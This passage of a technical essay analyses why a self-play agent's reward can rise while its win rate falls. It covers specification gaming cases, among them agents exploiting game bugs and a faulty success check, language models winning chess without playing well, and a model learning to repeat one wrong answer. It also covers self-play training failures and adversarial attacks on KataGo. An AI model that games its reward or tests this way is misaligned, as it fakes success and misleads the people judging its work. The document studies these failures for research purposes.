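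In PAIRED, a training method by Michael Dennis and colleagues (2020), three agents learn together. One builds levels, and the other two play them. The researchers want to train one player, the protagonist, and use the other, the antagonist, as a comparison. The builder's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, so it is zero when both players fail an impossible level or both find a level trivial. The builder should therefore look for levels that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist can't yet.

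Dennis and colleagues tried this on a robotics task in which the level builder could change the resistance of a joint while a player was moving. According to Dharna and colleagues, the builder seemed to distinguish between the two players, and it applied stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist. Suppose the antagonist scores 10 and the protagonist scores 2. The gap of 8 reflects a difference in skill if both faced the same forces, but the builder created the whole gap if both would have scored 10 under equal forces.

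Training failed in this setting. The researchers never fully established how the builder told the players apart, though the two may have drifted into different positions that let the builder identify them. There is no recorded fix. Rewards that depend on a difference between learners are risky when training several agents at once, because they can rise without any player improving.

### A faulty reward and a faulty simulator

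In some cases the reward is for the right outcome, but the agent gets it by exploiting a flaw in the game's software. Dharna and colleagues distinguish this fault from a flawed reward by how designers usually fix it, which is by changing the environment instead of the reward.

Early StarCraft experiments also had a faulty environment. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that in experiments without shaped rewards, the reward rose and the team assumed that the agents were learning to fight. The agents had instead learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units, which passed control to the game's built-in AI, a fairly good player. The designers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. The win rate would have been as misleading as the reward, because the built-in AI was winning the battles.

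*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an older case of the same kind. In 1997, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the candidates that score best. It opened with a move extremely far out on the board. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. Some language models have likewise won chess games without playing well.

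When an agent is rewarded for winning and wins through a bug, its return and win rate rise together, so neither curve reveals the bug. The two can diverge if the researcher trains the agent in one version of the game and tests it in another. The tic-tac-toe network, for example, would lose its advantage against a reference opponent that stored only the occupied squares. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) ran into this problem when they trained an agent for the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game. The agent learned to move in ways that kept the imitation monsters from firing or made their fireballs fade. Such a policy scores well in the imitation but fails in the real game, even though the reward is not at fault.

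The boundary between the two faults isn't sharp. Baker and colleagues changed both the reward and the playground to stop the hiders running away. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, so they treat a simulator bug as another mistaken assumption by the designer. That definition makes sense, but anyone fixing the agent still needs to know which part to change, because lowering the reward for captures won't stop an agent that crashes its opponents.

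The code that detects success can also be faulty. Martin Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on a NetHack task that required it to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The program counted 40 percent of the agent's games as successes, while earlier methods had often failed entirely. When the researchers looked at the games, they saw that the agent stayed on the first level, hunted for a yellow mold and ate it. The mold makes the agent's character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the program wrongly recorded a success.

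A Minecraft agent from OpenAI shows how a bug can look like specification gaming. The agent first learned from videos of human play, then received rewards for obtaining items. By clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment, it could make an item appear without crafting it. The reward code counted the item, but the agent couldn't use it, so it never progressed to a wooden pickaxe. A version that had learned only from the first minutes of human games avoided this bug, crafting real items and using them to obtain items with higher rewards.

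Dharna and colleagues note that an agent that has learned to reach the later items earns much less overall if it goes back to the glitch. The highest-reward policy therefore crafted properly, and the first agent got stuck before reaching it. Under the definitions used for game agents, this is an optimisation failure triggered by a bug, although anyone watching the agent collect useless items would probably call it reward hacking.

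### What the researchers measured

| Case | Success reported beside the reward | Opponents in training |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | No rate for the circling agent | None |
| Soccer robot | None | Not stated |
| CoastRunners | None; only the score | Other boats in the game |
| StarCraft, shields | No win rate | Built-in game AI |
| StarCraft, leaving the area | No win rate | Built-in game AI |
| Tetris | None | None |
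| NetHack Challenge | No rate of Ascension given | None |
| Slay the Spire 2 | Win rate of 40–50% while stalling | Scripted enemies |
| Pong | Game score, hidden from the agent | Built-in paddle |
| Claw | Only the judges' impression | None |
| Pokémon Red | No rate; the agent stopped exploring | Characters in the game |
| Hide-and-seek | Hiders always won | Self-play |
| PAIRED | No rate; training failed | Other learners, not copies |
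| Tic-tac-toe | "A lot of wins", without a rate | Other programs |
| NetHack, Oracle task | 40%, from a faulty check | None |
| Doom | Score inside the imitation | Imitation monsters |
| Minecraft | No rate; no pickaxe | None |

None of these cases shows a self-play agent whose return rises while its win rate against a fixed opponent falls. Hide-and-seek used self-play, but the hiders won. The Slay the Spire agent's published win rate went up. In Singh's run, the win rate against a fixed random player fell, but Singh attributes that to co-adaptation. The cases therefore support the first explanation only by analogy. They show that learning algorithms find repeatable rewards and keep collecting them, and it is reasonable to expect the same of an agent that plays against a copy of itself.

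### Collections of cases as evidence

Most of these stories circulate through three collections. Krakovna's list began in April 2018 with 30 examples taken from earlier lists, and anyone can submit more through a form. Krakovna checks that each entry is a case of gaming and not just a surprising result. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had counted around 60 examples.

Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. The people who ran the experiments supplied the accounts, which makes them more reliable than stories passed around at conferences. *AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026, extends the project to the rest of machine learning. It contains 26 accounts, 16 of them newly documented, although some of those add details to experiments already in print.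 Twelve appear in its chapter on reward hacking, while others describe successes, such as AlphaGo's unexpected moves against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

A repaired reward can fail again. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Peter Krcah, who used simulated evolution to breed creatures that jump and tried two rewards that both sounded like reasonable definitions of jumping. He first scored each creature by the greatest height of its centre of gravity, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold by growing a long pole with a heavy head and toppling over, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

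The collections can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many experiments ran without incident. Sixty cases could be 10 percent of 600 training runs or 0.1 percent of 60,000. Lehman and colleagues write that a mismatch between the intended and the actual goal is probably the most common source of surprises in digital evolution. This is an informed impression from people who run many experiments, but it doesn't estimate how often the mismatch occurs across all runs.

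The way cases are collected makes the problem worse. The call for *AI Finds A Way* asked for behaviour that had surprised an AI's creators, especially if it seemed unsafe, and the organisers also approached researchers who had already told them such stories. A boat circling in flames makes a good story, but nobody is likely to submit a board-game agent that takes a few too many pieces and slips from a 60 to a 45 percent win rate. People also tend to submit a case after they have found the loophole, so the collections leave out runs with the same symptoms but a different cause, such as unstable training. A researcher who sees the return rise and the win rate fall therefore can't use the collections to estimate how likely it is that the reward is the cause.

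Retellings also change some details. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI ran it in Universe, its own software for training agents, and doesn't describe it as one. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, while in OpenAI's account the agent was maximising the game's own score. The difference affects how the problem can be fixed, because a designer can remove a shaping reward and rely on the reward for finishing, but a game that scores only targets has no reward for finishing.

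In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran controlled experiments in four environments with deliberately faulty rewards and measured the true reward alongside the faulty one. They varied the size of the agent's network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one than weaker agents did. These results show much more convincingly than anecdotes do that the two measures can move in opposite directions as an agent improves. But because the rewards were faulty by design, the results don't show how often designers write faulty rewards by accident. Estimating that would require win rates from a complete set of ordinary training runs, including the uneventful ones.

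## Second explanation: the reward is sound and the training fails

An agent rewarded only for winning can still get worse at winning. It cannot earn reward from captures, so a real loss of strength must come from the training. Self-play makes such a loss more likely because it trains the agent to beat its current opponent, while the researcher tests it against a different one. Improvement against the training opponent usually brings improvement against the test opponent, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this.

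### Cycling, forgetting and co-adaptation

Rock-paper-scissors has a simple reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Suppose an agent repeatedly plays a copy of itself and switches to the move that beats that copy. It starts with rock, moves to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. Each version wins every game against the one before it, yet the fourth version is identical to the first. Against a reference opponent that always plays rock, the four versions have win rates of 50, 100, 0 and 50 percent, with draws counted as half a win.

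This pattern is called cycling. The agent never settles on the equilibrium policy, which plays each move a third of the time and averages 50 percent against any opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. One such form is fictitious play, in which the agent replies to the average of all its earlier versions instead of the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, that average approaches one third for each move. In practice, the agent usually learns an approximate reply to the latest version or a few recent ones, so the proof doesn't apply.

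Forgetting can happen even in a game without such loops. An agent's network uses the same weights in every position. Once its opponents stop reaching certain positions, no training game corrects the agent's moves there, and updates from other positions can make those moves worse. Co-adaptation speeds this up when two agents learn together. Suppose Green always begins by heading for the same corner in the territory game. Pink learns to cut it off, Green learns to go around, and after thousands of games both play well only in a few openings that no other player would choose. A new opponent that wanders across the board takes them into positions they haven't played for a long time.

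Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a restricted player's losses depend on whether its opponent keeps learning. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, each player puts in one chip and then passes or bets. With perfect play on both sides, the first player loses about 0.06 chips per game. Halfway through training, Kujur removed the first player's option to bet or call, so it could only check and then fold to any bet. The reward function stayed the same. The first player then lost 0.93 chips per game against an opponent that kept learning, 0.23 against a fixed equilibrium player, and 0.14 when all learning stopped at the rule change. When the first player kept a single choice, between calling and folding, it lost only 0.065.

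The largest loss follows from the rules. A player who always folds loses its chip to every bet, so a learning opponent soon bets with any card. Kujur's learner made 15 percent of its moves at random, and half of those were passes, so it bet 92.5 percent of the time and won about 0.925 chips per game. Kujur calls the mechanism co-adaptation, but the restricted player had no decisions left to adapt. The experiment is good evidence that a learning opponent can quadruple a loss under an unchanged reward, but weak evidence about ordinary training, where the rules don't change and both players can respond. It is also unclear whether training with larger populations of policies reduces the loss, as Kujur writes, because the printed losses grow from 0.275 with three policies to 0.598 with fifteen.

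### Credit assignment over 250 steps

Training with a sound reward can also fail because the algorithm can't determine which moves earned it. In Territory Paint Wars, discounting shrinks the result to about 8 percent of its value (0.99^249) at the first step. Singh gives this as the reason for changing how version 2 of the agent estimated the value of its moves.

The usual method trains a second output of the network, V(s), to predict the discounted return from state s. After each step, the algorithm computes how much better or worse things went than predicted:

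δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

It then scores the move made at step t by adding up the surprises that followed, with later ones counting less:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Singh's version 2 uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE) with λ = 0.95. Setting λ to 1 gives the Monte Carlo method of version 1, which scores an early move by everything that happens later in the game, discounted only by γ. When Singh set λ back to 1 in an otherwise corrected agent, it won only 9.6 percent of its games against the random player.

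Singh argues that the discount leaves the first 50 or so steps with almost no signal under the Monte Carlo method. That can't be the whole explanation, because GAE discounts the result just as heavily, and rewards for tiles and locks arrive immediately under either method. GAE's lower noise is a more convincing benefit. If every δ has independent noise of the same size, the variance of an opening move's score is about 50 times that of a single δ when λ is 1, but about 9 times when λ is 0.95. The Monte Carlo method then needs almost six times as many games to estimate the score equally well.

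Noise alone would leave the agent playing roughly at random, which wins 50 percent of games against a random player. An agent that wins only 9.6 percent has to play consistently worse than random. A policy that keeps walking into a wall or pressing lock on the same tile could lose this often, since even a random walker would paint more squares. Singh suggests that the agent had learned to rely on late-game cues, but didn't publish a description of its play.

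The change to λ is still useful evidence because λ isn't part of the objective. It affects how the learner estimates the value of a move but not how the objective ranks policies, so a collapse that depends on λ is an optimisation failure. The discount factor γ is harder to classify because lowering it makes learning less noisy but also makes early rewards worth more than the result, which can change the best policy.

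### The three versions of Territory Paint Wars

Singh's experiments are the most detailed published case for this explanation. Singh traces version 1's 26.8 percent win rate against the random player to five faults.

| Fault in version 1 | Correction in version 2 | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Winning earned nothing | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Reward |
| 0.05 for every existing lock, paid again on each step | 0.5 for each new lock, paid once | Reward, though Singh disputes this |
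| Monte Carlo returns | GAE with λ = 0.95 | Training |
| Positions from 0 to 9 and steps left from 0 to 250 fed in unscaled | All inputs scaled to between 0 and 1 | Training |
| The player with more total reward counted as the winner | The player with more tiles wins | Measurement |

Version 2 corrected all five, but its win rate against the random player still fell from 73.5 to 21.6 percent by game 12,000, while Pink and Green stayed level with each other. Singh calls this competitive overfitting, another name for co-adaptation. The only change in version 3 was that a uniformly random player, instead of Green's network, chose Green's moves in a randomly selected 20 percent of training games. Ten runs of version 3 averaged 77.1 percent at game 12,000, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points and a range from 55.7 to 93.9.

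Versions 2 and 3 have the same reward formula, so the formula alone doesn't force the agent to play badly. Another of Singh's runs supports this. Singh removed the ±1 for the result from version 3, leaving only the rewards for tiles and locks, and the agent still won 87.1 percent of its games, compared with 93.9 percent for the same random seed with the full reward. If the tile and lock rewards had been steering the agent away from winning, removing the only reward for winning should have lowered its win rate much more.

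The evidence comes from one author, one game and one algorithm, and it has other weaknesses. Version 2 ran only once, ending at 21.6 percent, and Singh's significance test compares ten runs of version 3 with that figure as if every run of version 2 would have ended there. Each of the other ablations (runs that leave out one correction) is also a single run, and all of them use the seed that happened to give version 3 its best result. Singh did not test the lock bonus or the method of deciding the winner separately, so the experiments do not fully support the claim that each of the five faults contributed critically.

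The random player is also a doubtful test of version 3. Singh describes the results against it as generalisation, but version 3 had played it in about 2,400 training games. It was no longer strictly a reference opponent, so the 77.1 percent measures success against a familiar opponent. The random player is also so weak that an agent could beat it nearly every time and still lose to a competent beginner.

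One ablation fits Singh's account badly. The agent with unscaled inputs ended with a win rate of 12.6 percent, which Singh again attributes to co-adaptation. But this run kept the random opponent in a fifth of its games, which is supposed to prevent co-adaptation. Around game 8,400, Pink was winning at least 97 of its latest hundred training games. If that count includes the games against the random player, about 20 in each hundred, Pink must have won at least 17 of those. It then lost the ability to beat an opponent it still played regularly, which looks more like unstable learning than specialisation against Green.

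### Whether the collapsed pair was in equilibrium

Singh describes the outcome of version 2 as a Nash equilibrium between two narrowly specialised policies. This can't be an equilibrium of the game itself, because an equilibrium policy in a symmetric win-or-lose game has an average win rate of at least 50 percent against any opponent. Pink's average win rate against random moves was 21.6 percent. Green could therefore have raised its win rate against Pink from about 50 to about 78 percent by moving at random, whereas in an equilibrium neither player can gain by changing its policy.

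The two policies might have been in equilibrium for the shaped reward, which the agents were learning to maximise. Rewards for locks don't cancel between the players, so the guarantee of 50 percent doesn't apply. By switching to random moves, Green would have gained 2 × 0.284, or about 0.57 points per game, from winning more often. But each lock is worth 0.5 points, so, leaving tiles aside, Green would have lost points overall by switching if its learned policy made two more locks per game than random play.

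Singh's description therefore conflicts with Singh's diagnosis. If the pair was in equilibrium, the reward allowed two bad players to settle into stable play, which is a specification error. If the reward was sound, the pair hadn't reached an equilibrium, and training was still moving through policies, as it does with the rock-paper-scissors agent. Version 3 is consistent with both possibilities, because a random opponent in a fifth of the games could break up a bad equilibrium as well as prevent co-adaptation.

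The rules of the game make a training failure more likely all the same. Locks are permanent, so a player who locks 51 of the 100 tiles is certain to win. Without discounting, that player earns at least

51 × 0.1 + 51 × 0.5 + 1 = 31.6.

A losing player holds at most 49 tiles and can't have locked more than it holds, so it earns at most

49 × 0.1 + 49 × 0.5 − 1 = 28.4.

Painting a tile and locking it takes two steps, so an agent needs little more than 100 of the 250 steps to lock 51 tiles against an opponent that hardly gets in the way, such as a random player. An agent that was good at collecting this reward would therefore beat the random player almost every time. One that lost nearly four games in five was probably collecting much less reward than it could.

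Returns from games against the random player would settle the question, but Singh gives only a range of returns for version 2. It isn't clear that the return rose while the win rate fell. If the return fell too, this is an ordinary case of failed training, with no divergence between return and win rate.

### Whether the lock bonus of version 1 was a specification error

Singh also argues that the lock bonus in version 1 was not a misspecified reward. Locking tiles is good play, so the bonus had the correct sign, but its size caused the problem.

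This explanation has some merit. A perfect learner with this bonus would lock as many tiles as possible as early as possible, and would usually end up with more than half the board. Very large returns mainly cause trouble for imperfect learners, because the network has to predict values in the tens or hundreds, and its errors can be larger than the small differences between good and bad moves. On this view, the bonus is a training problem, like the unscaled inputs.

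But a reward term can have the right sign and still be misspecified. In the invented board game, the reward for captures had the right sign, yet farming captures yielded more than finishing the game once that reward exceeded 0.039. Multiplying the whole reward by 1,000 doesn't change the best policy, but multiplying one part changes what the agent gives up to get that part. Under the bonus of version 1, a player with 40 locks that stand for 200 steps on average gets 400 points and can lose the game by 40 tiles to 60, while a player with 60 locks that stand for 60 steps on average gets 180 points and wins. The reward ranks the loser above the winner, so it was misspecified in the ordinary sense. The players best at collecting the bonus would also have won, however, so this may have done little damage, and the harm probably came mostly through the training.

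The size of the problem is uncertain as well. Singh reports returns between −10,000 and +10,000 by game 30,000. The printed bonus can't produce that range, because it is never negative and an agent with all 100 tiles locked for all 250 steps would collect only 0.05 × 100 × 250 = 1,250 points. Either the program's bonus was larger than the printed formula gives, or the figure includes something that Singh doesn't describe.

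### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak attackers

Some evidence comes from KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human. It learns from self-play to predict who will win and to choose moves accordingly. Wang and colleagues trained attackers against it. Each attacker started from random weights and played frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as the attacker improved. The attacker learned only from its own moves, but it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

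The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, by luring it into passing too early. Training the attacker took less than 0.2 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against premature passing and trained a second attacker, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. The second attacker won 95.7 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (positions examined) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits per move, the attacker still won 72 percent.

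Both attackers beat KataGo, which beats professionals, yet both lose to amateurs. This is a rock-paper-scissors loop at the top level of play, where earlier research had predicted such loops would be rare.

KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to a small share of the self-play games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. All three defences failed against attackers trained afterwards, whose best win rates were 92, 90 and 78 percent, though the results depend heavily on how far the defender searches.

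| Defence | Attack trained afterwards | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in self-play, December 2023 network | Offers two stones as a gift | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Ring capture | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same defence, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
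| Same | Final attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring capture | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helps the defender but does not make it safe. The attack's win rate fell from 65 percent when the defender searched with 4,096 visits to 27 percent when it used 65,536, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely remaining cause, because the weakness survived a change of network. They suggest that an agent that only plays an equally strong opponent with the same way of evaluating positions has little reason to explore, and can get stuck with a faulty rule for deciding which groups are safe. They don't rule out a general weakness of neural networks, and they didn't train a Go program without self-play for comparison.

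The nine-round experiment also tested a remedy similar to Singh's. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker, close to Singh's 20 percent against the random player. It soon won more than 95 percent of those games at moderate search, and it kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds because its training data still included them. Then a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of KataGo's compute, beat it four times in five at 512 visits. Adding an opponent to the training mix reliably fixes the results against that opponent but is much less reliable against others, which Singh did not test.

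Unlike the collapsed agent, KataGo kept getting stronger overall, and nobody has shown that it lost an earlier ability to resist the attacks. The Go results establish that self-play with a sound reward can leave enormous gaps in an agent's play that a perfect learner wouldn't have. Because the attackers trained solely to find such a gap, the results don't show that an agent's win rate against an ordinary opponent will fall, as Pink's did.

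### Language models trained by self-play

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. A single model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and received +1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game. They hoped the habit of reasoning would carry over to mathematics and other tests.

The two players don't always have equal chances of winning. Suppose the first player wins 60 percent of tic-tac-toe games and loses the rest. Its average return is +0.2 and the second player's is −0.2. A simple learning rule multiplies each update by the return, so it tends to reinforce what the first player wrote and discourage what the second player wrote, regardless of how good either was. Liu and colleagues subtracted a running average of the return, kept separately for each game and seat, so that only results better or worse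 than usual changed the model.

Without the subtraction, the written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and the average score on the outside tests fell from 44 to 40 percent. Liu and colleagues put the collapse within 100 training steps in one passage and after 200 in another. With the subtraction, the reasoning settled at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40 to 47 percent. The reward was the same in both cases, so the collapse was an optimisation failure. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of the updates, because its effects cancel over many samples. It only makes the updates less noisy.

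However, the model is rewarded for winning, not for reasoning, so if it stops reasoning but plays just as well, it hasn't failed at its objective. The reported decline is on outside tests, so a falling win rate would have been better evidence for game agents.

The same experiments show that adding a random opponent isn't a general solution. Liu and colleagues found that training only against a random player also made the models collapse, whereas Singh found that a random player in a fifth of the games helped. The two results are compatible, since some games against weak opponents can preserve old skills, but a model that plays only weak opponents learns very little.

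In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied self-play with no board or opponent to beat. In one role, a language model writes short Python programs, and in the other it predicts what they print. A filter admits a program to the training data only if it runs and prints the same output when run again. The reward compared each prediction with the program's real output. With this same reward, accuracy rose from about 14 percent to 71 percent with the filter and fell to 0.2 percent without it. Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more for stability than the reward does.

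This is only an analogy for game agents, with the choice of opponents in place of the filter, and only part of the experiment supports it. In other runs, the model earned reward when its 16 attempts at a problem agreed, whether or not they were correct. Without the filter, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned full reward at almost zero accuracy. Pu and colleagues call this reward hacking. Under the definitions for game agents, it is a specification error that the filter happened to suppress.

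The runs that used the real output as the reward are better evidence for a training failure. Without the filter, their data filled up with programs whose output changes from one execution to the next, so even a good prediction might earn nothing. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every program has only one output. Without the filter, the model with the correct reward no longer collapsed. It scored 50 percent, close to its starting score of 53 percent, compared with 61 percent with the filter.

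## Third explanation: one of the two curves misleads

The first two explanations assume that the agent did collect more reward and did get weaker. But the logged return isn't always the quantity that training maximises, and the win rate depends on the opponent, how draws are scored and the number of games. A researcher who overlooks this may try to fix a reward or training algorithm that wasn't faulty.

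### Discounted training and undiscounted logs

Correct potential-based shaping adds the same constant to every policy's discounted return. Training logs, however, often add up rewards without discounting. The payments γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) over a game of T steps, with zero potential at the end, then sum to

−Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_(T−1))]

because each potential in the bracket appears once multiplied by γ and once with a minus sign. The bracket depends on how the agent plays, so the logged total can drift.

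In the repaired capture game, the potential is 0.1 for each opposing piece off the board and γ is 0.99. Suppose an early checkpoint wins 80 percent of its 250-step games and keeps five opposing pieces off the board on average. Its logged return is 0.6 for the results minus 0.01 × 0.5 × 249 for the shaping, or about −0.65. A later checkpoint wins 40 percent and keeps one piece off the board, so its logged return is about −0.2 − 0.25 = −0.45. The logged return has risen by 0.2, although the win rate has halved and the discounted return, which the algorithm maximises, has fallen.

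With a negative potential, such as minus the distance to a goal, the deduction becomes a bonus. An agent that stands still at a potential of −1 receives 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 on every step, so the logged reward rises as games get longer. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that a loop gives no shaping reward, because individual steps around the loop can each give a positive reward.

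The mismatch also exists without shaping. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (2021) gives the example of simulated control tasks, where researchers train agents with a discount factor of 0.99, which gives most weight to roughly the next 100 steps, but evaluate them by the undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps. Removing the discount from training can make results worse. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) tried factors of 0.99, 0.9975 and 1, and the lower ones gave better final results even when measured without discounting. Logging both the discounted and undiscounted sums takes little effort and shows whether they diverge.

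### Games cut off by a time limit

If a game stops at a time limit and the program doesn't set the final state's potential to zero, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) stays in the discounted return. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the final state depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return is no longer the same as maximising the original one. With ten pieces off the board at step 250, the leftover potential adds only about 0.08 to the discounted return, but it adds 0.99 to an undiscounted log, almost half the difference between winning and losing.

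Whether this affects only the log depends on how the training program treats the cut-off. If it treats the cut-off as a real ending, the leftover is part of the objective and the problem is in the reward itself. Other programs add the network's prediction of what the agent would have earned had the game continued. Shaping lowers an accurate prediction by exactly Φ(s_T), so the leftover cancels in training and remains only in the log. When the rules themselves end the game at a fixed step, the potential should be zero at that step. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits this remedy to Grześ (2017), and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same condition.

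### Changes of scale and of opponents

Many training programs divide rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary, which keeps the numbers at a size the network can handle. If the log records rewards after this division, the logged reward can rise because the divisor shrinks, even if the agent earns no more. If an agent earns 8 points per game throughout training, the log shows 2 when the divisor is 4 and 4 when it is 2. The divisor shrinks as games become more alike, which can happen because the agent keeps playing the same way. The logged reward also jumps when a designer raises the reward for captures halfway through training.

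A changing mix of opponents can also raise the average return. Suppose an agent earns 2.8 per game against weak opponents and 0.8 against strong ones, and a fifth of its games are against weak ones. Its average is 0.56 + 0.64 = 1.2. Later it earns only 2.4 and 0.6, but three fifths of its games are now against weak opponents, so its average is 1.44 + 0.24 = 1.68. The average return has risen by 40 percent even though the agent does worse against both kinds of opponent. Adding random players to the training games, as Singh did, can change the average in this way. If training instead moves from weak opponents to strong ones, the return may fall while the agent improves. Reporting a separate average for each opponent avoids both errors.

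### The opponent and the scoring

The win rate's largest weakness is that it depends on the choice of opponent. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) tests small networks, whose weights were written directly by language models, on simple chess endgames. In one test, against a lone king that moved at random, the network playing with a rook checkmated in 78.5 percent of games and the one playing with a queen in 19.5 percent. Against a perfect defender, the figures were 2.5 and 14.0 percent, which reversed the ranking of the two networks.

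Scoring rules can also reverse a trend. If one checkpoint has 60 wins and 40 losses and the next has 50 wins, 10 losses and 40 draws, the score rises from 60 to 70 percent when a draw counts as half a win, but falls from 60 to 50 percent when only wins count. Counting unfinished games as losses similarly penalises an agent that has become more patient and now reaches the move limit in a winning position. Publishing wins, draws, losses and time-outs separately lets readers check whether the scoring rule explains the trend. The code that determines the winner also needs checking. The first version of Territory Paint Wars did this by comparing the players' rewards, so its win count wasn't independent of the reward.

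### Ratings within a closed pool

A rating combines many match results into one number, but only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. *Game Arena* (2026) rated ten language models on chess games among themselves and gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview 1325 and Grok 4 773. On the usual chess scale, that gap predicts that Gemini would score about 96 percent against Grok. Adding 1,000 points to all ten ratings would predict the same results, so neither number shows how well the models would do against a club player. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed tests of chess-playing language models and concluded that ratings from different papers cannot be fairly compared with one another or with those on sites such as Lichess.

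A self-play agent's rating can rise without any gain in strength. Suppose each saved version beats the one before it 64 percent of the time, which is worth 100 rating points. If the versions form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors, the fourth plays exactly like the first, but a rating based only on games against the previous version puts it 300 points higher. Conversely, if the program holds the pool's average rating constant, an unchanged agent loses points whenever stronger versions join.

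The same lack of a fixed order among players affects a plain win rate. A new version may beat every other opponent more often but lose more often to the one reference opponent, because it plays poorly against that opponent's style. Testing against several reference opponents with different styles makes this easier to notice.

### The action rule and sampling error

During training, an agent usually picks its moves at random according to the probabilities its policy gives them. In tests, many researchers make it play the most probable move every time, which can turn a good policy into a bad one. For example, a rock-paper-scissors agent that plays rock with probability 0.34 and paper and scissors with 0.33 each gives opponents almost no advantage to exploit. If it always plays its most probable move, it always plays rock and loses every game to an opponent who plays paper. The training returns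 and test win rates therefore measure different behavior, even when they come from the same agent.

Always choosing the most probable move can also make the sample much smaller than it looks. If both players and the game are deterministic, every game with the same seating is identical, so a hundred games split between the two seatings contain only two different games.

Even if all the games are independent, a score near 50% over 100 games has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points. The difference between two checkpoints with 100 games each has a margin of about ±14 points.

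Looking for the peak of a curve makes this worse. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50 percent and each plays 100 games. The best result will average about 59 percent by luck, while the checkpoints after it will average about 50. The curve appears to peak and decline even though the true win rate never changed. Testing the apparent peak again in new games removes this bias.

### Exploitability

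A stricter measure avoids the choice of opponent by taking the worst one. For a symmetric game scored by wins, with w(b, a) again standing for the win rate of b against a,

exploitability of a = (highest w(b, a) over all possible opponents b) − ½

Exploitability is zero for an equilibrium policy and 50 percentage points for a policy that some opponent beats every time. In games with payoffs other than a win or a loss, it is how much more the best possible opponent gains on average than it would if both sides played perfectly.

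Exploitability can improve while a win rate falls. Suppose the reference opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. An agent that always plays rock scores 62.5 percent against it. If training moves the agent to the equilibrium policy, its score drops to 50 percent, but its exploitability drops from 50 points to zero. A researcher who watched only the win rate would call this a decline, because the agent no longer takes advantage of one weak opponent, even though no opponent can now beat it on average.

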